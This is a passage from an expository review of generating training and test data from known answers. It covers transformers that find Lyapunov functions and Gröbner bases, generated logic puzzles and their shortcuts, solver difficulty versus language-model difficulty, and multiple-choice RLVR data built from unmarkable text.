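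They tested how many systems to build around each V, keeping the total at a million systems. Accuracy on solver-made systems was 58% with one system per V, 73% with up to five, 76% with up to 25 and 68% with up to 100. Training on several systems with the same V may help the network identify which parts of a system are relevant to V, until there are too few different functions.

### Checking a proposed function

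Because the planted V is not the only correct answer, Alfarano and colleagues graded the network's answers with several verifiers. For polynomial systems, a program takes the network's V and tries to write both −∇V · f and V minus a small positive polynomial as sums of squares. Success proves that V is a Lyapunov function.

For systems that don't allow this method, one verifier searches numerically for a point where V breaks a condition. It can miss such a point, so passing this check doesn't prove that the conditions hold. A separate program, dReal, checks whole ranges of values instead of single points and can prove that the conditions hold within a chosen ball around the origin, but not for all values.

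When a verifier times out, the network's answer is counted as a failure. Alfarano and colleagues ran the verifiers on functions that were correct by construction. The sum-of-squares program timed out after ten minutes on 10.4% of them and dReal on 17.4%, though neither rejected any. The network's accuracy may therefore be somewhat higher than reported.

### Adding a few solver-made examples

The transformer trained on a million backward polynomial systems solved 99% of held-out systems from the same generator with one guess. On the other tests, where it could make 50 guesses, it solved 73% of the solver-made systems with Lyapunov functions but only 35% of those with barrier functions, which may be zero away from the origin and are somewhat easier for solvers to find.

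Mixing in a very small number of solver-made examples raised these scores:

| Added to a million backward systems | Lyapunov test set | Barrier test set |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 35% |
| 30 barrier examples | 75% | 61% |
| 300 barrier examples | 83% | 89% |
| 30,000 barrier examples | 89% | 95% |
| 100 Lyapunov examples | 82% | 29% |
| 10,000 Lyapunov examples | 86% | 38% |

The 300 barrier examples made up 0.03% of the training data. They improved results on both test sets, whereas the Lyapunov examples helped little with barrier functions. The network probably learned from the barrier examples what such systems and answers look like, since so few examples could hardly have taught it a new method.

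The paper's headline figure of 84% is also for the network trained with 300 added examples, but it comes from a different test set of 1,500 systems that SOSTOOLS can solve. The network without the added examples scored 54% on that set, so the gain is 30 points, and comparing the 84% with the 73% would understate it. Alfarano and colleagues also gave 75 of these problems to 25 first-year master's students, who each had half an hour to work on three. The students solved 9.33% of them.

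More varied training data also helped. In the workshop paper, a network trained on non-polynomial systems solved 83.1% of a solver-generated test set of polynomial systems, compared with 77.1% for a network trained on small polynomial systems.

### What the low score on random systems means

Every system in these tests had already been solved. To test the methods on unsolved systems, Alfarano and colleagues drew random systems and discarded those that a quick test of behaviour near the origin showed to be unstable. The table gives the percentage of the remaining systems for which each method found a function that passed verification.

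| Method | Polynomial, 2–3 equations | Polynomial, 2–5 equations | Non-polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-squares search | 1.1 | 0.7 | – |
| LyzNet, the best earlier neural method | 4.3 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Transformer, barrier examples only | 11.7 | 8.0 | – |
| Transformer, backward data and 300 barrier examples | 11.8 | 10.1 | – |
| Transformer, also with non-polynomial backward data | 11.2 | 9.9 | 12.7 |

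The earlier neural methods are at a disadvantage here because they were designed to find functions that hold near the origin, not everywhere. The 12.7% figure depends on the numerical verifier. With dReal, it drops to 8.3%, mostly because of timeouts.

The 99% and 10.1% success rates are not directly comparable, because every held-out system has a Lyapunov function, while an unknown share of the random ones has none. For example, the system x′ = −x + x² passes the quick test because it returns to zero after a small push. But if x starts above 1, it grows without limit, so no V can work for all x. If 12% of the random systems had Lyapunov functions, the network would have found 84% of them, compared with about 20% if half the systems had one.

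Part of the fall does come from distribution shift, as results for a smaller network in the same paper show. After training on backward data alone, it solved 100% of the held-out systems and 70% of the solver-made ones, but only 2.3% of the random systems with two or three equations. When barrier examples made up 0.1% of its training data, it solved 9.2% of those random systems. At least 9.2% of them must therefore have Lyapunov functions, so the network trained on backward data alone solved at most a quarter of the random systems that have one. Its score on solver-made systems was a poor guide to how many it would miss.

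The table also suggests that backward data were not essential for beating the older methods. A transformer trained only on 300,000 barrier examples did equally well on the small random systems and two points worse on the larger set, though the systems it trained on had at most three equations. However, those examples took 9,670 processor hours to make, while a million backward systems and 300 barrier examples take about 220 hours.

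Verified answers can also serve as new training data. When Alfarano and colleagues continued training the network on 1,000 random systems it had already solved, its score on fresh random systems rose from 11.7% to 13.5% for systems of two or three equations and from 9.6% to 11.9% for systems of two to five. Training on 5,000 solved systems gave no further gain and lowered the score on solver-made Lyapunov systems from 84% to 72%.

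The kind of V that the generator draws limits what a network learns. Networks trained only on polynomial V failed on the system x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y, because it has no polynomial Lyapunov function. A network trained on non-polynomial data produced V = ln(1 + 5x²) + y², which is correct and close to the function that mathematicians published for this system in 2011.

### Right terms with wrong coefficients

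*SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026) tested the transformer against other methods on 109 systems from the control literature and 600 generated by the protocol of Alfarano and colleagues. Each method had 300 seconds per system, and V only had to work in a bounded region. SOSTOOLS solved 68 of the published systems and the transformer solved 41. On the 400 generated polynomial systems, SOSTOOLS solved 174, the transformer solved 81, and the Python sum-of-squares search that Alfarano and colleagues had used as their baseline solved 92. The transformer therefore loses its lead over sum-of-squares methods in this setting. This does not contradict the earlier comparison, because the transformer had learned to look for functions that work for all values, and a function for a bounded region is easier to find.

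The most informative test separates the terms of V from their coefficients. In 2x² + 2xy + 2y², the terms are x², xy and y². Once the terms are fixed, V and ∇V · f are both linear in the coefficients, so a standard optimisation program can fit the coefficients to the Lyapunov conditions at a few thousand sample points. When Fu and colleagues kept the transformer's terms and refitted the coefficients, the number of solved systems rose from 141 to 263 of the 600 generated ones and from 41 to 59 of the published ones. Many of the failures were therefore due to wrong coefficients. Similarly, the integration network often found the form of an integral but got a constant wrong.

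Their own method trains a small language model to propose only the terms, using 30,000 pairs that include data from Alfarano and colleagues with the coefficients removed. This training raised the number of generated systems solved using the model's proposals from 126 to 297, and the number of published systems from 78 to 85. It closed 36% of the gap on generated systems and 23% on published ones, as one would expect if constructed data help most on systems like those in the data. A local search that adds, removes or exchanges terms, and further training on 820 systems the search had solved, raised the totals to 326 and 92.

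Other researchers avoid labelled pairs. *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) treats each system as a separate optimisation problem over possible formulas and fits V to that system's sampled trajectories.

### Gröbner bases

In *Learning to Compute Gröbner Bases*, Kera, Ishihara and colleagues (2023) built training data backwards for another hard task, simplifying systems of polynomial equations. A Gröbner basis is a set of polynomials that has the same solutions as the original system but is easier to solve, much as Gaussian elimination simplifies linear equations. Computing one is NP-hard, and in the worst case the time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

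The answers are easy to sample because many bases have a simple form. If a system has finitely many solutions and none is repeated, its basis after a random change of coordinates almost always consists of one polynomial in the last variable and an equation that gives each other variable in terms of it. An example is

y² − 3y + 2 = 0 and x − y − 1 = 0.

The first equation gives y = 1 or y = 2, and the second then gives x = 2 or x = 3. The generator can draw such a basis by choosing random coefficients, as long as the polynomial in the last variable has the highest degree.

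It must then disguise the basis without changing its solutions. Suppose it adds x times the second polynomial to the first, which gives

p = x² − xy + y² − x − 3y + 2,

and then adds y times p to x − y − 1, which gives

q = x²y − xy² + y³ − xy − 3y² + x + y − 1.

The problem is now p = q = 0, and its label is the original pair. The steps are reversible, since q − y · p gives x − y − 1 again, so the new system has the same solutions as the original. Kera and colleagues write the general procedure as multiplication by three random matrices. The first and third add multiples of some polynomials to others, and the second shuffles the order.

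A random system with more equations than variables usually has no solution, and its basis is just the number 1, so forward generation from such systems would give nearly every problem the same label. Forward generation can also be slow. For 1,000 five-variable systems known to have solutions, the fastest of three standard algorithms took 164 seconds to compute the bases, while the backward generator made the same number of pairs in eight seconds. With two variables, the times differed little.

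After training on a million pairs with fractions as coefficients, a transformer gave the exact basis for 93.7% of new two-variable systems and 86.5% of five-variable ones. The five-variable systems had to be much sparser to keep the input short, so the difference between the scores does not reflect the number of variables alone. In arithmetic modulo 31, accuracy was lower, between 29% and 51%, again mostly because of wrong coefficients. The transformer still chose the right terms in 77% to 84% of those cases.

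Kera and colleagues aimed only for accuracy on systems from their own generator. They argue that a network cannot efficiently solve an NP-hard problem in general, and that users know in advance what kind of system they need to solve and can generate data to match. But these kinds differ widely. For example, cryptographers work with dense quadratic polynomials and systems biologists with sparse ones.

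*HATSolver* (Malhou, Perret and Lauter, 2025) reports that *Geometric Generality of Transformer-Based Gröbner Basis Computation* (2025) proves the generated systems are sufficiently general. Shafiq and colleagues nevertheless describe the data as quite biased in how many polynomials the problem has relative to the answer.

They also point out that a predicted basis is hard to check. A program can easily confirm that a set of polynomials is a Gröbner basis, but not that it is a basis for the original system. In the example, a network might answer x − 2 = 0 and y − 1 = 0. This is a Gröbner basis, and its solution satisfies both p = 0 and q = 0, but it omits the solution x = 3, y = 2. During testing, comparing the answer with the stored label reveals the error. A user with a new system has no label, whereas a verifier can check a proposed Lyapunov function without one.

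Malhou and colleagues kept the backward data but changed the network to process each term and polynomial separately before combining them. They report computing bases for systems with up to 13 variables, compared with five in the original work. Because their training data come from the same kind of generator, these systems are larger but no more varied.

*Computational Algebra with Attention* (2025) instead uses a transformer to guide an exact algorithm for border bases, a related way of simplifying polynomial systems. For four variables, the network trained only on systems of degree 2, but it sped up the algorithm by a factor of up to 1.8 on systems of degree 3 to 8. The training and test systems came from the same sampling procedure.

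## Logic puzzles generated from their answers to test language models

Developers can also write a satisfiability problem in ordinary sentences and give it to a language model as a puzzle. In the best-known kind, the zebra puzzle, the solver uses clues about a few people or houses to work out who has what. A program can choose an answer first and then generate clues that fit it, making as many new puzzles as a test needs.

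### From an arrangement to a list of clues

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each have one drink (tea, milk or water) and one pet (cat, dog or fish), and no two of them share a drink or a pet. There are six ways to assign the drinks and six to assign the pets, which makes 36 arrangements. The puzzle builder picks one arrangement as the answer, in which Ana has tea and the cat, Ben has milk and the dog, and Cleo has water and the fish. The builder then adds clues that are true in this arrangement and counts how many arrangements still fit all the clues.

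| Clue added | Arrangements that fit |
|---|---|
| None yet | 36 |
| 1. Ben drinks milk. | 12 |
| 2. The tea drinker has the cat. | 4 |
| 3. Cleo does not drink tea. | 2 |
| 4. Cleo has the fish. | 1 |

The puzzle now has a single answer, but clue 3 is no longer needed. Cleo has the fish and the tea drinker has the cat, so Cleo cannot be the tea drinker. The builder can delete clue 3, but deleting any other clue as well would let four arrangements fit.

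*MultiZebraLogic* (2025) favours informative clues by keeping a proposed clue only if it changes the number of solutions, then checking at the end whether each clue can be dropped. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a full set of clues and removes some. Its program fills a grid at random, lists every clue of its permitted types that is true of the grid, and removes clues for as long as the answer stays unique. To keep the puzzles from becoming too easy, it picks direct clues such as "The tea drinker lives in House 3" for removal more often than negative ones. The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles with two to six houses, two to six attributes and an average of 10.4 clues. The largest puzzles have about 10¹⁷ possible arrangements.

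### Proving that no other arrangement fits

Planting an answer guarantees that the puzzle has a solution, but not that it has only one. To check for other solutions, the builder gives a solver the clues plus the condition that at least one drink or pet differs from the planted answer. If the solver proves that no arrangement satisfies all of these conditions, the planted answer is unique.

Showing that a puzzle has only one solution requires an unsatisfiability proof, which in general has no short certificate. Lin and colleagues note that solving such puzzles is NP-complete. Their generator doesn't have to find the answer, but it still has to run a solver, and run it again for every clue it tries to remove. This is practical only for puzzles small enough for the solver to handle.

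Puzzle writers who don't check that their clues allow only one solution sometimes make mistakes. *Solving Logic Grid Puzzles with an Algorithm that Imitates Human Behavior* (2019) examined 77 published puzzles and found seven whose clues allowed more than one solution. Another six had a single solution only if the reader also used information from the opening story.

A puzzle does not need a unique solution if the grader checks the answer against the constraints instead of comparing it with a stored one. *ASP-Bench* (Szeider, 2026) does this for 64 problems, each with an easy and a hard version. The model must translate each problem into a logic program, from which a solver computes the answer. For many of the hard versions, Szeider generated a feasible solution first and built the constraints around it. Some problems require the best solution, such as the cheapest schedule. For these, the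 grader also needs the optimum, because the solution generated first may not be the best one.

The guarantee that each puzzle has exactly one solution can also help a model more than it should. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate each clue into a function call and passed the result to a solver. If the solver finds no arrangement, the translation must be too strict, and if it finds several, the translation must be too loose. In both cases the model tries again. This feedback, together with a check that every clue has a translation, raised one version of the small model Qwen3 4B from 53.8% to 65.7% on the puzzles of Lin and colleagues, and another version from 82.6% to 84.9%. The feedback would be less reliable for a task like planning hospital shifts, where there is no guarantee that exactly one schedule works.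 It also misses errors that leave a single wrong arrangement, such as translating "Cleo has the fish" as "Cleo has the dog".

### Rules first or truth values first

As with formulas, shortcuts are a greater risk when the answer is a plain yes or no. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, tested this with two generators for the same task. A problem consists of facts, rules and a query. For example:

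- Facts: B, C.
- Rules: if A and B, then D; if B, then E; if B and C, then F.

The label is "true" if the query follows from the facts and rules, and "false" otherwise. Here E and F are true, while A and D are false because nothing proves them. Problems have 5 to 30 such statements and need up to six steps of reasoning.

One generator, a forward generator, draws the facts, the rules and the query, then applies the rules until it can work out the label. The other first assigns true or false to each statement, then draws facts and rules consistent with those values. For example, if B is true and D is false, it cannot add the rule "if B, then D". It also arranges the statements in layers and gives each true statement a rule whose conditions are true statements one layer down, so that a proof exists. Both generators can produce every problem of this kind and differ only in how often they produce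 each one.

Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, an early transformer that classifies text, on each kind of data. They had already shown that BERT was large enough for the task by setting its weights by hand so that it solved every problem of up to ten steps. The table gives the percentage of test problems that the trained networks classified correctly.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
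|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Truth values first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Truth values first | Truth values first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Truth values first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Truth values first, altered | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

A network that had learned the rules of logic would have scored the same on both kinds of test. Training on a mixture of the two kinds of data did not solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues slightly altered the second generator so that its problems tended to have more alternative proofs, the network trained on the mixture fell to 55.2% at six steps.

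They traced part of the failure to the number of rules. Adding a rule can make a new statement provable but can never undo a proof, so a query is more likely to be true when the problem has many rules. In the rules-first data, 49.9% of problems with 38 rules had the label "true", compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. This link comes from logic rather than from how the problems were constructed, but a network can still use it as a shortcut. The exact relationship between the number of rules and the label depends on the generator, so the shortcut fails on other data.

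To test whether BERT relied on this cue, Zhang and colleagues made a version of the rules-first data in which half the problems were true at every number of rules up to 80. The original network's accuracy at six steps fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on the balanced problems. A network trained on the balanced data scored 94.4% on them and 68.1% on the truth-values-first test, where the original had scored 57.3%. The cue therefore explains some of the gap between the generators, but not most of it.

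A query is also more likely to be true when there are more facts and when the rules have fewer conditions. Balancing several of these cues at once soon requires generating many more problems. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are true. Among those that also have exactly 58 rules with a certain average length, 99.1% are true. Because only 0.9% are false, the generator would have to make about 56 times as many problems and discard most of them to raise the false share to half without shrinking the dataset.

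BERT answers after a single pass through the text, whereas current language models can write out a long chain of steps first. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how current models reason, but better evidence about testing. As with query containment, held-out problems from the same generator gave only the higher score of 95.5% and did not reveal the lower score of 57.3%.

### Difficulty for solvers and for language models

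A generator also lets developers set a puzzle's difficulty, but they need a way to measure it. In 2025, Lin and colleagues found that most models struggled once a puzzle had more than about 10 million arrangements, or once the solver Z3 ran into more than 20 contradictions that forced it to backtrack. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o1, solved 81.0% of the puzzles. Both measures rise with puzzle size, and larger puzzles also take longer to read, so these results do not show whether puzzles are hard for language models for the same reason they are hard for solvers.

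Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, separated solver effort from size using unsatisfiable formulas built on networks. Each link in the network is a variable, and each point requires either an odd or an even number of its links to be true. In a triangle whose three corners each require an odd number, the counts at the corners must add up to an odd total. But every true link touches two corners and is counted twice, so the total must be even, and no assignment can satisfy all three corners.

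Standard solvers combine clauses two at a time instead of adding up totals like this, and how long that takes depends on the shape of the network. The proof grows exponentially with the size of the network if the network is an expander, in which every large group of points has many links to the rest, but stays fairly short if the network looks like a ladder. Although the two kinds of formula have almost the same number of clauses per variable, at about 60 variables the solver Glucose typically ran into 5,550 contradictions on the expanders and 117 on the ladders.

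Verma asked three language models whether each formula was satisfiable. If the formulas that are harder for solvers were also harder for language models, the models would do better on ladders than on expanders. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with 60 formulas of each kind.

| Formulas | Correct verdict | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expander (hard for solvers) | Unsatisfiable | 18 | 53 | 30 |
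| Ladder (easy) | Unsatisfiable | 38 | 22 | 47 |
| Random, many clauses (easier still) | Unsatisfiable | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| Random, few clauses | Satisfiable | 92 | 100 | 38 |

Llama 3.3 did 20 points better on the ladders and Mistral 17 points better, but Llama 4 did 32 points worse. The average difference across the three models was 1.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The test is less decisive than it appears from the solver's results. The models were tested only on formulas with 12 to 30 variables, because their accuracy on larger ones approached zero. At 12 to 24 variables, Glucose hit only about three and a half times as many contradictions on the expanders, compared with almost fifty times as many at 60. The models' verdicts are also weak evidence about their reasoning, because Llama 4 answered "satisfiable" for practically every random formula, and a model that always answered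 "unsatisfiable" would have scored 100% on the first three rows.

Another of Verma's experiments shows how much the wording can matter. It used five pigeonhole formulas, which state that every pigeon can have its own hole even though there is one fewer hole than pigeons. Llama 3.3 correctly labelled all five unsatisfiable in their standard form. Verma then renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, which doesn't change the logic, and the model was right on 6.7% of the new versions. Its earlier correct answers probably came from recognising the standard form. Llama 4 was wrong on all five originals and nearly all the new versions.

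These three models answer without a long chain of reasoning, so Verma also measured how much text a reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, wrote before answering. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, it wrote more on the ladders than on the expanders. The dense random formulas are the easiest unsatisfiable ones for Glucose, but Nemotron was right on 3.6% of them and reached the limit every time it gave an answer.

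Difficulty changes again when a model can use a solver to do the search. Szeider gave the ASP-Bench problems to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that could write, run and correct programs. The agent solved all 128 problems in every run. The average number of times it had to run code ranged from 3.7 for the hard zebra puzzle to 26.0 for a problem about assembling DNA sequences. Zebra puzzles were among the easiest because the agent only had to state the clues correctly for the solver to find the solution.

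### Writing the puzzle before its formal version

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *HyperLogic* that turning a description into precise conditions is part of the reasoning. They object that puzzles a program writes from a formal structure largely remove this step, because the text comes from conditions that already exist. The zebra puzzles are a clear example, since Skaisgiris and colleagues could cover the clues with functions for eight clue types, and their language model mainly had to recognise the type and fill in the names.

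*HyperLogic* therefore starts from text:

1. Undergraduates who had taken logic courses wrote 228 short problems in Chinese.
2. AI agents rewrote them to make them harder, without solving them.
3. Two other agents, based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, independently translated each finished problem into formal conditions, and solvers computed the answers.
4. A human expert reviewed both translations with the help of an agent. A problem entered the benchmark only if the two corrected translations gave the same answers.

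The Base set has 195 problems with 922 questions in total. The Hard set has 100 problems with far more possible arrangements. On the Hard set, the models also had a sandbox where they could write and run code. In a further condition, they also had the modelling library used to produce the answer key. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Base | Hard | Hard, with code | Hard, with code and library |
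|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.6 | 13.7 | 40.3 | 45.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.2 | 15.6 | 55.7 | 57.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.9 | 4.0 | 41.3 | 43.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.5 | 12.0 | 39.3 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.8 | 9.3 | 26.0 | 20.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 45.6 | 3.0 | 20.7 | 31.3 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 44.6 | 5.0 | 26.0 | 33.7 |

Three of these models (GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3) also solved between 98.5% and 100% of a sample of 200 puzzles from Lin and colleagues' benchmark. The new problems are clearly harder, but the results only partly support the idea that the difficulty comes from formalisation. All seven models scored between 83.9% and 89.8% on the undergraduates' original problems, which also began as text, so the difficulty came mostly from the rewriting.

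Scoring also accounts for some of the drop. A Base problem has 4.7 questions on average and counts as solved only if the model answers all of them correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 92.6% of the individual questions correctly, more than its 89.8% on the original problems. Zhang, Peng and colleagues found that 50% to 64% of each model's errors on Base consisted of missing a valid case or including an invalid one, while 12% to 26% consisted of misreading a rule. Puzzles rendered from a formal structure also test the ability to keep track of cases. The results on Hard support the objection better, because no model solved more than 57.0% even with code to do the searching.

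Writing the text first also makes the labels less certain. Zhang, Peng and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 42.5% of the formalisations in FOLIO, an earlier benchmark that people wrote in English and formalised afterwards. Their own procedure is more careful, but its answer key began as translations by two of the tested models, which then took the top two places on Base. If both models had misread a sentence in the same way and the expert had missed it, their mistake would be scored as correct.

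### Fresh seeds and learned generators

A published test can end up in the training data of later models, which may then remember the answers. This problem is called contamination. With a generator, developers can replace the test at any time, because a new random seed (the number that determines the generator's random choices) gives new puzzles of the same kind. They can also use seeds to check for contamination. If a model does much better on puzzles from published seeds than on puzzles from secret ones, it has probably memorised some of the published puzzles.

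But a model can also learn how a generator writes its puzzles. In *The Bicameral Model*, Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026) linked two copies of a very small language model so that one could write constraints for a solver while the other answered the puzzle. They trained only the link, using puzzles from their own generator. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved after training for the same length of time.

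| Clues in the training puzzles | New puzzles from their generator | Puzzles of Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Their own style | 81.1 | 10.3 |
| Style of Lin and colleagues | 8.0 | 45.3 |
| Both | 87.0 | 48.3 |

The 81.1% comes from puzzles new to the system, so memorised answers cannot explain it. Yet on another set of zebra puzzles the system solved only 10.3%, while a single copy of the small model, without the link or the solver, solved 37.5%. Flamant and colleagues conclude that the system relied heavily on memorised clue patterns, and suspect that a larger model would be less rigid. Comparing results on puzzles from published and secret seeds would not have revealed the problem, because both sets would have contained the familiar clues.

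How much familiarity with the generator helps a model depends on the kind of answer required. Lin and colleagues fill their grids at random, so a model familiar with their clue types may read the clues more easily but still has to work out the arrangement. If it solves nearly all of their larger puzzles from fresh seeds, it can solve that kind of puzzle, though perhaps not the same problem worded differently. Success on fresh seeds is weaker evidence of ability when the label is yes or no, because every new problem contains the same cues, such as the number of rules, which BERT relied on.

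## Reinforcement-learning tasks made from text with no checkable answer

Many recent language models learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model (called the policy) writes several answers to the same problem, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the right ones more likely. RLVR needs problems whose answers a program can mark, such as generated logic puzzles, but most of the reasoning that people have written down has no such answer.

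*Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) describes text that developers usually leave out of reinforcement learning because it has no checkable answer. Many solutions on a competition mathematics forum are proofs, which a simple program cannot mark. Textbook questions in medicine or economics often call for several paragraphs of explanation. Even programming problems can lack test cases. One collection contains 1.66 million synthetic problems, but its makers obtained test cases for only 380,000.

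Problems with checkable answers also stop being useful as the model improves. If the model solves a problem on every attempt or on none, all its answers get the same score, so there is no better answer to reinforce. Lu and colleagues examined a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already trained for more than 20,000 GPU hours on 136,000 problems. It still gave both right and wrong answers on only about a quarter of them.

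### Removing a step and asking for it back

Lu and colleagues turn unmarkable text into multiple-choice questions.

1. They give GPT-5 a text that contains reasoning, such as a textbook question with its solution.
2. GPT-5 picks several consecutive steps that matter to the reasoning and replaces them with a gap. The removed steps become the right answer.
3. GPT-5 writes at least ten distractors, which are wrong replacements of similar style and length.
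4. The policy reads the text with the gap and chooses from a list of options in random order. A program checks whether it chose the removed steps.

One of their examples comes from a chemistry textbook. Adding ammonia to a copper sulfate solution produces a precipitate and a dark blue solution, and the question asks for the reactions. The textbook's answer explains that ammonia acts as a weak base and generates hydroxide ions (OH⁻), then lists three reactions. GPT-5 removed the first. The second, which is still visible, is

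Cu²⁺ + 2OH⁻ → Cu(OH)₂.

The options include these four:

- NH₃ + OH⁻ ⇌ NH₂⁻ + H₂O
- NH₃ → NH₄⁺ + e⁻
- NH₃ + H₂O ⇌ NH₄⁺ + OH⁻
- NH₃ + H₂O ⇌ NH₄⁺ + O²⁻

The missing reaction must produce the hydroxide that the next one consumes. The first option consumes hydroxide, and the second and fourth have different numbers of hydrogen atoms on their two sides, so the answer is the third, which is the textbook's reaction. A policy could also choose the third option with less chemistry, since the visible text mentions generating OH⁻ and only that option has OH⁻ on its right-hand side.

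With three answer options, most of the mathematics questions were too easy for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which tended to look for flaws in the options instead of working out the missing steps. With nine, the model was right on some attempts and wrong on others for more than 70% of the questions. Lu and colleagues also considered having the policy write the missing steps itself, with another model as judge. In that setup, the policy failed every attempt on over 83% of the questions, largely because it solved the whole problem from scratch instead of filling the gap.

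### Size of the dataset and gains from training

The resulting dataset, GooseReason-0.7M, has more than 700,000 questions in mathematics, programming and science. It added over 450,000 problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved on some attempts but not others, about 13 times as many as remained in its old training set.

Lu and colleagues also trained a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the old problems until it stopped improving, then continued training it with and without the new questions. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

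| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 42.6 | 60.3 |
| 333 steps on the old problems | 71.7 | 53.5 | 64.4 |
| Then 156 steps on the old problems | 70.4 | 53.9 | 62.9 |
| Or then 270 steps with new questions added | 73.8 | 55.7 | 66.8 |

The last two runs differ in length as well as data, but the new questions also helped in a comparison from scratch where both runs had 200 steps. After another 1,100 GPU hours, the smaller model's science score had risen by 3.5 points with the new questions and by 0.1 without them. Most of the benchmarks are not multiple-choice, so the policies had learned more than how to pick from a list.

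Lu and colleagues made 180,000 questions from web pages for cybersecurity, a field that had no open RLVR data. GPT-5 first extracted or summarised a useful passage from each page. A hundred training steps raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average on three cybersecurity tests from 74.6% to 79.0%. Most of the gain came from one multiple-choice test, where the score rose by 10.4 points, compared with 2.3 and 0.7 on the other two.

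### What the label certifies

Differentiation guarantees that a backward-generated integral is correct, whereas the label here shows only which option came from the source. If a forum user made a mistake in a proof and GPT-5 removed that step, the mistake is labeled as the right answer and the policy is rewarded for choosing it. The programming questions have a similar weakness, because a language model wrote the source solutions and there are no test cases to check them.

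A distractor can also be correct. Lu and colleagues told GPT-5 to write wrong replacements, and judged its mathematics, programming and science questions good enough to use without further processing. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) did check for this problem, in distractors that a model wrote for 5,000 medical exam questions. In 222 questions (4.4%), at least one distractor meant the same as the right answer, such as "thiamine" for "vitamin B1". The rate may differ for the longer passages in GooseReason, but a policy that picks such an option there is marked wrong for a correct answer.

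The training gains show that the data are useful despite whatever errors they contain, but not that the labels are true. A test made this way would measure agreement with the source, including its mistakes.

### Telling the options apart by style

In GooseReason, the right option comes from the source text and GPT-5 writes the wrong ones. If the two differ in style, a policy could learn to choose the option that doesn't sound like GPT-5 instead of reasoning. Xin (2026) tested GooseReason for this artifact in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*.

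Xin computed five statistics for each option that don't depend on what the option means. They measure how many rare words it has, how much its word lengths and sentence lengths vary, how unpredictable its characters are, and how far its mix of parts of speech departs from a reference. Xin then tested whether two kinds of classifier could separate right options from wrong ones using only these five numbers. The table gives each classifier's AUROC, which is the probability that it ranks a random right option above a random wrong one and would be 0.5 for guessing.

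| Options | Boosted trees | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| All 315,499 | 0.562 | 0.551 |
| Mathematics | 0.584 | 0.598 |
| Science | 0.583 | 0.569 |
| Programming | 0.416 | 0.503 |

An AUROC of 0.562 is only slightly better than chance. By a normal approximation, always choosing the highest-ranked of four options would give the right answer about 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A policy also receives the text, so it might detect differences that these five numbers don't capture.

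For programming, Xin inspected ten questions and found that every distractor was the right answer with one token changed, such as < turned into >, much like an inserted bug. Options this similar have nearly the same statistics. (They also both come from language models here, so the contrast is not between human and generated text.)

Similar statistics explain a score near 0.5, but not one as low as 0.416, because reversing that classifier's ranking would give 0.584. The low score may result from how Xin divided the data. If options from the same question ended up in both the training and test sets, the closest training match for a right option would usually be one of its own distractors. A classifier that relies on close matches would then tend to rank the right option too low. Boosted trees can learn such matches more easily than logistic regression, which scored 0.503.

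One-token changes can leave another clue, which appears only when the options are compared with each other. Suppose a question has these four options:

- `while i < n: s = s + i`
- `while i > n: s = s + i`
- `while i < n: s = s - i`
- `while i < m: s = s + i`

Taking the most common token at each position gives the first line, from which the others were made. This is a form of the majority vote from the satisfiability section. It works when the distractors change different tokens, and it requires no understanding of the program. Xin's classifiers could not detect this pattern because they scored each option separately, and neither Xin nor Lu and colleagues tested whether policies use it.

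### Testing whether a policy uses the difference

To test whether a policy exploits the difference in style, Xin made a control version of the data. A small language model paraphrased every option in the mathematics and science questions, right or wrong, so that the same model had worded them all. For programming, it only renamed variables and changed formatting and comments, because a full paraphrase might have fixed the errors that made the distractors wrong.

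Xin then trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B on the original questions and another on the control version. Each copy had 1,000 questions per subject to train on. Xin tested both on 900 new questions in three forms: original, fully paraphrased, and paraphrased except for one distractor. Xin expected a policy that relied on style to favor the unparaphrased distractor. The "exploitation gap" is how much lower accuracy is on this third form than on the fully paraphrased one.

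| Policy trained on | Original | Paraphrased | One distractor unparaphrased | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 28.3% | 21.2% | 19.1% | 0.021 |
| Control questions | 29.9% | 23.3% | 20.7% | 0.027 |

The policy trained on the original questions had the smaller gap, so Xin found no sign that it had learned to use the difference in style. The two gaps differ by only about five questions out of 900.

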